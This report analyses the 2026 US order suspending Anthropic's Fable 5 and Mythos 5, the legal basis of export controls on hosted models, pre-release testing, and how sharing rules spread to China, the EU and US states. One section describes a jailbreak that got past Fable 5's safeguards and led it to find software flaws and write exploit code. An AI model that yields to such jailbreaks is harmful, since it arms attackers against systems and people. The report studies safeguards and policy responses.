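Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but not their citizenship. Many people also reach a model through another company's product. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for affected businesses, warns that a sales platform or coding tool may send requests to a controlled model automatically. A business using such a tool might have to find out which of its employees and contractors were foreign, and whether any of their work reached the model indirectly.

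Even with a good identity check, a company would struggle to comply with an order that covers "any" foreign national. If a service had 100 million foreign users and its check wrongly passed one in a thousand, 100,000 of them would still have access. An order that allows no errors gives a cautious company a strong reason to switch everything off.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations without a licence. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on it, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

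The letter of 26 June was much more workable than the order it amended, because Anthropic could check whether an organisation was on the list but could not determine every user's nationality. The letter also let foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations use Mythos 5. But the listed organisations were all American. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign, so some of the defenders the project was meant to help had to wait longer.

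*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while other companies offered comparable capabilities. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that the government got much of what it wanted, since Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised officials earlier access to future models.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

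The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

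In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one that would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

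This is persuasive evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could have repeated the tests, so a false claim would have been risky. They are weaker evidence of what else the technique could do. A prompt that works on one codebase may well work on others, and three days after the launch officials could reasonably worry about that.

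Officials have said little about their reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). The assessments come from CAISI, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the emergency is hard to understand, though it could have thought them strong overall and still wanted this gap closed.

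Rozenshtein also describes a less flattering explanation, that the government issued the export order to punish Anthropic. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with the company, which had refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove the motive, but a secret letter to a company the government was already fighting was bound to raise suspicion.

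Anthropic closed the gap with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, the same problem Hugging Face had when it tried to investigate an attack. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the new classifier added little security against this particular technique and inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

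Both sides lacked an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their scale would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability and breadth. It might score higher for ease and discoverability, because asking a model to fix flaws in code is an ordinary request. The scale would have shown where the two sides disagreed in June, though it would not have ended the argument.

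If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order was both too broad and too narrow. It cut off every user, including Americans and the defenders in Project Glasswing, but left other models that could do the same work available to anyone. The government reportedly had no plans to control those models.

### Is a prompt an export?

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They are quick because they need no public notice or comment. Kessler told the committee that, unlike licence applications, the letters don't need sign-off from other departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

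Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's essay finds its legal basis odd. The letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, but it cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

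A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might try to control, and the table combines that account with the Harvard essay's.

| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone sending the files abroad or giving a foreign employee access to them | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
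| Dangerous answers | A provider whose model gives foreign users information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | Arguable, but the June letter did not mention individual answers |
| Any use of the model | A provider with any foreign user | Doubtful, because users never receive the technology |

The argument over the broadest option depends on what counts as a "release". Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer who gives secret designs to a foreign colleague in Texas may therefore have exported them. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable 5 users likewise never see the model's weights,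 architecture or source code.

According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about, makes access equivalent to release. The essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code.

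That comparison seems right for ordinary users, who ask a model for help with tasks like fixing a spreadsheet and aren't trying to distil it. It is weaker for a group running thousands of accounts to train a competing model. Requiring a licence to collect a model's answers in bulk would address distillation much more directly than banning every foreign user, although Commerce would still need the legal power to impose that requirement.

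Export law is more promising as a control on a model's answers than on access to the model. Just Security argues that answers can already fall under export law, because it covers information based on what the information does, but that the responsible agencies have given no authoritative guidance on how to apply the rules. A control on dangerous answers would not affect most users. But it would depend entirely on the provider's filters, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether those worked well enough.

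In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. That is a fair reading, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power they think an agency already has. Despite this doubt, Rozenshtein thought the day before the letter became public that the government had a plausible legal framework. The Harvard essay, written after the letter was public, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

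On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

BIS might have had a stronger case if it had classified the models on its published control list, but the administration had abandoned the category that covered weights, 4E091, a year before. Even if 4E091 had been active, it would not have done what officials wanted in June, because a control on weights would not have affected ordinary foreign users of Fable 5.

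### Weights that are already public

According to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026), export controls have a far worse record with digital goods such as software and data than with physical goods. A hosted model is a partial exception because its developer can turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours, but a developer can't do this with published weights.

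Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right points. The clearest opportunity comes before publication, when one known company holds the weights. After that, a rule about the weights would have to bind everyone who has a copy. A government can still control the powerful chips needed to run the largest models, or impose legal obligations on the companies that rent those models out. Either would hinder a large operation much more than a single cheap attack.

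US law also has little power over foreign developers. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, and the Commerce Department could not have forced Z.ai to withdraw it.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that reviews should be backed by a ban on models that fail, and that both should cover open-weight models. It also reports the usual objection, from the AI reporter Tony Peng, that published weights spread around the world in minutes and a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Peng is right about weights that are already public. The objection is much weaker against testing an American company's model before it publishes the weights, because there is nothing to recall yet and it is clear who must comply.

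### Testing before release

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Such tests are a better basis for a rule than training compute because they measure what a model can do. But a threshold based on hacking might miss a model that is exceptional at biology but ordinary at computer security.

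Thirty days is also a short head start. If defenders can fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, and trusted partners have the model for all thirty days, defenders will fix about 21% of the flaws before release. The testing may be more useful than the delay, since officials could use the results to identify which models need a longer delay.

In early August the White House finished the framework the order called for and showed it to staff from large technology companies, but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the best models from US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models.

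If the report is accurate, the rules exempt open-weight models from review even though they need testing before release more than hosted models do, because the developer cannot fix or withdraw them afterwards. The likely justification was that open models had not yet reached the level of the top US models. That was true when the report appeared on 5 August, but by the end of the month Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks without human help. An American review could not have stopped Z.ai, but the reported exemption would also let an American company publish a similar model without review.

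The exemption could also tempt a company to publish weights to skip the review, though few would give up the income from a leading hosted model to save 30 days. A better rule would apply the same capability threshold to every US developer and exempt open models below it. Nearly all open models would then be exempt, including the small ones that universities and startups depend on.

### Voluntary or not?

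Executive Order 14409 says it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government created one anyway, because it now decides which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but Conner's case rests mostly on statements by companies and officials.

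The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Between those dates, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

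The White House disputes this description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two unnamed sources who say the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denies in the same report that the administration approves releases by private companies. Kessler's testimony makes this denial hard to accept at face value. When a member of Congress asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know that if they do not follow the executive order's path, BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

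Conner is therefore right about the effect, at least for the largest US companies, because a review is not really voluntary if a company that declines it risks losing its product overnight. A licensing statute would still differ in law, because it would give the government a clear power to refuse a license, while the June order rested on a theory about exports that a court might well reject. But a company that wants government contracts, or is about to sell shares to the public as Anthropic was, has good reason not to challenge such an order in court.

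Conner objects to officials restricting models without published rules, not to the power itself. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. But without published rules, nobody outside government could tell, for example, if officials gave one political party early access to a model before an election and refused the other, or held back a company's model to help a competitor.

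The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News. A month later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer outside the meetings cannot prepare for a test if it doesn't know whether the test applies to its model. A ban on sharing with foreign governments could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

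Some secrecy is justified. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which techniques officials fear most. Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Slow rule-making would be a poor way to deal with a model that is already helping people attack hospitals. Emergency powers can provide a faster response, if they expire quickly unless someone justifies them in public.

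Proposals for the alternative are surprisingly similar. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure, and Conner would add mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Under all these proposals, the government could keep its test questions classified and still publish which models must be tested, how long officials have to decide and how a developer can appeal.

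## Do strict sharing rules in one country change laws elsewhere?

Even a carefully written US statute could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. Supporters of strict rules often hope that other countries will follow one country's example, leaving few places where a company could lawfully publish a dangerous model. Sceptics expect other governments to ignore the rules, attract the customers those rules exclude, or retaliate by restricting something of their own.

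Other kinds of regulation have spread from one country to others, as supporters hope strict sharing rules will. On AI, governments have so far converged much more on testing and disclosure than on limiting who may have a model.

### How a rule spreads

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way strict European Union rules change what companies and governments do elsewhere, although the EU cannot compel them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies also sell EU-compliant products in other countries, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects.

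Companies are more likely to use one standard everywhere if the strict market is too large to abandon, if customers there keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse, and if maintaining two versions is expensive. Selling only the compliant version is cheaper when E > cR, where E is the extra cost of a separate version for the rest of the world, R is the company's revenue there, and c is the share of that revenue it would lose by selling the compliant version instead. For example, suppose R is $5 billion and a second version would cost an extra $80 million. If c is 1%, the company would sell one version and lose $50 million, but if c is 10%, it would build the second version to avoid losing $500 million.

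Legislatures may copy a foreign law because they think it is good, because they want easier trade with the country that wrote it, or because it was proposed in international negotiations. Companies that already follow the foreign law also have less reason to fight a similar domestic one.

A strict rule can also provoke retaliation or lead countries that depend on the restricted product to develop their own. Governments can negotiate common limits, which is slow but lets each side make its restriction conditional on the other's.

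Siegmann and Anderljung were writing mainly about product rules, such as risk-management and record-keeping requirements for medical devices that use AI. A ban on publishing weights spreads much less easily. A government can enforce a product rule by keeping violators out of a market they want to sell in. But a foreign developer that gives its weights away may earn little in the strict country, and people there can download the files anyway. A developer based in the strict country has to obey the ban worldwide, because a file published anywhere is available everywhere. This gives its foreign competitors an opportunity and little reason to stop publishing their own weights.

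A publication ban also achieves less than a testing requirement when only some countries adopt it. If four of the five countries with leading developers require testing, most leading models get tested, but if those four ban publication instead, everyone can still download the fifth country's best model.

The US order of June 2026 had an unusual de facto effect abroad, because Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everybody. For nearly three weeks, people in Paris and Tokyo could not use Fable 5, although French and Japanese law had not changed.

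### China's open models and its proposed export controls

China is the most important test, because its companies publish the best open-weight models. Strict US controls on advanced chips probably made these companies share their models more openly, instead of encouraging similar restrictions in China. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open weights as a way to make up for a shortage of computing power, which the US controls have made worse. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Publishing a model helps because outside developers improve it for free and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it.

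Some Chinese scholars see openness as a way to spread China's standards. Zhang Huibin, a law professor cited by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries given capable open models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. This would be a Brussels effect that relied on free models instead of a large market. An official said in July that people had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users, but Beijing would still have a lot to lose if it stopped open releases.

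Chinese officials were nonetheless considering limits. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 8 July, said that the Ministry of Commerce had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the past month and discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Reuters' sources said that any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether there would be any.

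Nine days later, China's president, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was about risk and keeping AI controllable, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two, though some observers thought the speech had settled the matter. Webster's reading has held up better. The talks did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3's weights on 27 July or Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3's in August, but in October the government proposed controls.

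*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, a joint announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October 2026, proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the controls would apply when a restricted technology moves from China to another country, in an interview published as 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

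| How a Chinese technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Online, through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Not covered, even if the model is restricted |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |
| New open-source release of a restricted AI technology | Automatic licence, granted almost at once |
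| Restricted model installed on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |
| Technology on the prohibited list, such as AI that generates and alters malicious code | No export |

Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reported for the Associated Press that the restricted category could include models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size. GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks, is far below it, with 753 billion parameters. The capability test or a separate entry for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws might cover a similar model in future, but GLM-5.3 is already public.

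The proposal would limit sharing only mildly. A company could still publish a very large model, but it would have to apply for a licence first. That requirement still matters, because a ministry that sees every major release in advance could later refuse some of them without a new system.

One part took effect on 16 October and requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual". The public consultation ended on 15 November,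 and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

### What would Beijing have done without the US order?

The Chinese proposal came four months after the US order, but a lot else happened in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; China orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders |
| May | At a roundtable convened by a Supreme People's Court body, a Chinese legal scholar proposes three levels of control for open-source AI |
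| Early June | China tightens control over foreign deals involving Chinese technology |
| 12 to 30 June | The US order restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June and July | The Ministry of Commerce discusses limits with AI companies |
| 16 October | China proposes the export controls |

The ministry's proposal to add 40 technologies to the catalogue at once is unusually large. The July 2025 revision added one technology, removed three and modified another, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reported. It was only the fourth revision, according to JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency. The ministry called the new revision routine because it has adjusted the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, but that does not explain the scale.

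Strict rules in one country may lead another to retaliate with controls of its own, as China has done before. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. Ten days later, China announced controls on rare earths produced abroad, as Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Geopolitechs notes that people called these controls China's version of a US rule that covers some foreign-made goods.

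The October 2026 proposal does not look like retaliation. The ministry said it was not aimed at any country. Governments often say this, but in August the same ministry had openly described measures against American companies and products as necessary retaliation, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). The timing also makes retaliation less likely, because Washington lifted its order on 30 June. Three weeks later, Chinese regulators were still consulting companies about tighter controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

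The design of the Chinese proposal is the best evidence that it was not retaliation. The US order cut foreigners off from hosted models, so a government retaliating in kind would have made DeepSeek block American users. The Chinese proposal expressly leaves foreigners' online access alone.

It is harder to rule out that China copied other countries' rules. The ministry said that all major economies had some export controls in these fields and that China had drawn on international practice. The closest US precedent is the January 2025 rule on closed model weights. Like the Chinese controls, it covered transfers but not published weights. But the US government withdrew it before companies had to comply, so China would have been copying a rule the US had abandoned. The similarity may also be weak evidence of copying, since almost all export controls apply to technology crossing a border.

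Alarm at Mythos Preview's abilities is a better-supported cause. Two of the Reuters sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the model could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. The proposal's main security examples, malicious code and the discovery of software flaws, fit that worry. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), thought China might "make the same calculation as the US" once open models approached Mythos's abilities. Two governments facing the same danger could adopt similar rules even if neither paid attention to the other's laws.

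However, this alarm is hard to separate from the restriction on Mythos. Anthropic gave the model mostly to American organisations, so Chinese companies could not use it for defence, even though attackers might use it against them. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. The limited release may therefore have encouraged China to develop the restricted capability itself, much as US chip controls encouraged the Chinese planning for self-reliance that MERICS described in 2023.

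China had also been tightening its control over technology before the US order, through the April decision on Manus, the May roundtable and the early June rules. The registration requirement covers Chinese technology whose owner becomes foreign, as happened when Meta bought Manus. In *China wants the world to use its AI*, Tan (2026) wrote in July that curbs on the best models would be the logical extension of a years-long strategy. Singer and Sheehan (2025) had already argued in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy moves between control and growth depending on how strong China thinks its technology and economy are.

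A rough calculation gives the chance that the US order caused Beijing to propose such controls. Suppose the probability of a proposal was p₀ without the order and p₁ with it, and that the order never made a proposal less likely. The chance is then (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, which is about 13% if p₀ is 70% and p₁ is 80%, and 50% if p₀ is 40% and p₁ is still 80%. These numbers are assumed, but the steps China took in April and May make the first pair more plausible. The order may still have affected the proposal's details or made it easier to defend abroad.

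A real ban on publishing Chinese weights would probably depend even less on American law. Webster infers that officials did not see the open release of Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people can run such a model at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which can, already has better ones. This reason for allowing open release gets weaker as Chinese models improve and become cheaper to run. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to China itself could change the government's mind. If someone used a Chinese open model in a serious attack on a Chinese company, that would presumably influence the government more than any American rule.

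### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act treats open weights more leniently than closed ones. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from preparing some of the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

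The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Developers must test these models and reduce their risks, whether the models are open or closed. The Act contains no general ban on publishing their weights, but a developer might struggle to show that it had reduced the risks of a model it could not recall, so strict enforcement could limit sharing.

Many capable open models will fall outside the EU AI Act's systemic-risk category unless the European Commission designates them individually. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Kimi K2.5 was trained with a little over half the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

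The Act's testing rules are well suited to a Brussels effect. Few large developers want to abandon the European market, and a company that has evaluated a model for the EU can use the same results elsewhere at little extra cost (c is small in the earlier comparison). But such evaluations cannot all be credited to the EU, because many leading developers had promised similar ones at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before the Act's duties applied. They also have their own reasons to know what their models can do. European law may have had the smaller effect of making those promises harder to abandon.

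The EU AI Act contains no ban on open release for other countries to copy. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to be more likely than the United States to adopt laws similar to the EU's (a de jure effect), since it had often done so before. China's October proposal is also lenient towards open source, but it works through export licences, while the AI Act regulates models offered within the European market. The shared leniency more likely comes from each government's own reasons for wanting open models than from China copying the EU.

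The loss of Fable 5 in June gave Europeans another such reason. A French bank or a German hospital that had built a service on the model lost access because of an American decision and could do nothing about it. The natural response is to want a model that nobody abroad can switch off. That favours European developers or downloaded weights, including Chinese ones, and does little to build support for a European ban on open release.

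Singapore's national AI programme had already built a model on Alibaba's Qwen by January 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. That was five months before the US order, so the order can't have caused the choice, though it may have made it look wiser. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises developing countries better access to AI. China's draft export controls would give member countries easier terms for some technology exports. A country that relies on this help has little reason to copy a rule that would cut off its own supply.

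### State laws and the Senate draft

The clearest example of legislatures adopting similar rules is within the United States. The details in the table come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| State law | In effect from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
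| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Legislators do sometimes copy rules from elsewhere. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework. Both states' laws apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the two legislatures are unlikely to have picked that figure independently. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that Californian AI rules might spread through copying, though they were thinking of federal law.

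New York might have passed some AI law anyway, since its legislators were already working on one and had the same worries about powerful models. California's influence is more visible in the wording and thresholds than in the decision to legislate. Disclosure rules spread, with audits added later, but none of the duties in the table limits who may download a model.

Disclosure rules spread easily for the same reason that European testing rules do. Once a company has written a safety framework for California, it can publish the same document for New York. The audits in Illinois will cost more, but a company can show one audit report to several governments. A state ban on publishing weights would spread less easily, because a developer in another state could ignore it and residents could still download the files.

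The Senate draft goes much further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the federal government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

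If Congress passes something like this, the US will have a statutory restriction on sharing models. The EU and China already have comparable powers, which also cover hosted models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for many public services. But there is little sign that the senators took the idea from either, and domestic events could explain it. Mythos had alarmed officials, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the June order had shown that export law was an awkward way to control a model. Cruz said the work concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

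The draft would also override state AI laws. A company that faces several state regimes has good reason to prefer one federal rule, so by passing strict laws first, the states may have made a federal law that replaces their own more likely.

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter AI legislation than the EU, and that a "Washington effect" was therefore unlikely. The draft's power to block models before release could now make the United States stricter than the EU on this point, though much would depend on how readily each used its powers. Even then, other countries might not copy it, especially those with little to block because their developers have not reached the frontier.

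### Limits by agreement

The United States and China have achieved more by negotiating than by copying each other's rules, but so far they have agreed on nothing about sharing models. The two countries have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The channel might help one government warn the other about an attack with an open-weight model, but it does not commit either government to preventing the model's publication.

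Violations of a joint limit on publishing the most dangerous weights would be easier to detect than violations of many arms agreements, because a company cannot publish a model for the whole world in secret. But detection alone would be of limited use, since the files would already be public when the other side complained. The two governments would have to test models before release and trust each other's results, or at least agree on what to test.

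China would also give up more than the United States. The strongest American models are mostly hosted already, so their developers would lose little from a limit, while Chinese companies depend on open weights for attention, foreign users and outside improvements. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as easier access to advanced chips, which Washington has restricted for years. An agreement would also have to include France, because Mistral publishes open-weight models, and any other country whose developers came close to the frontier.
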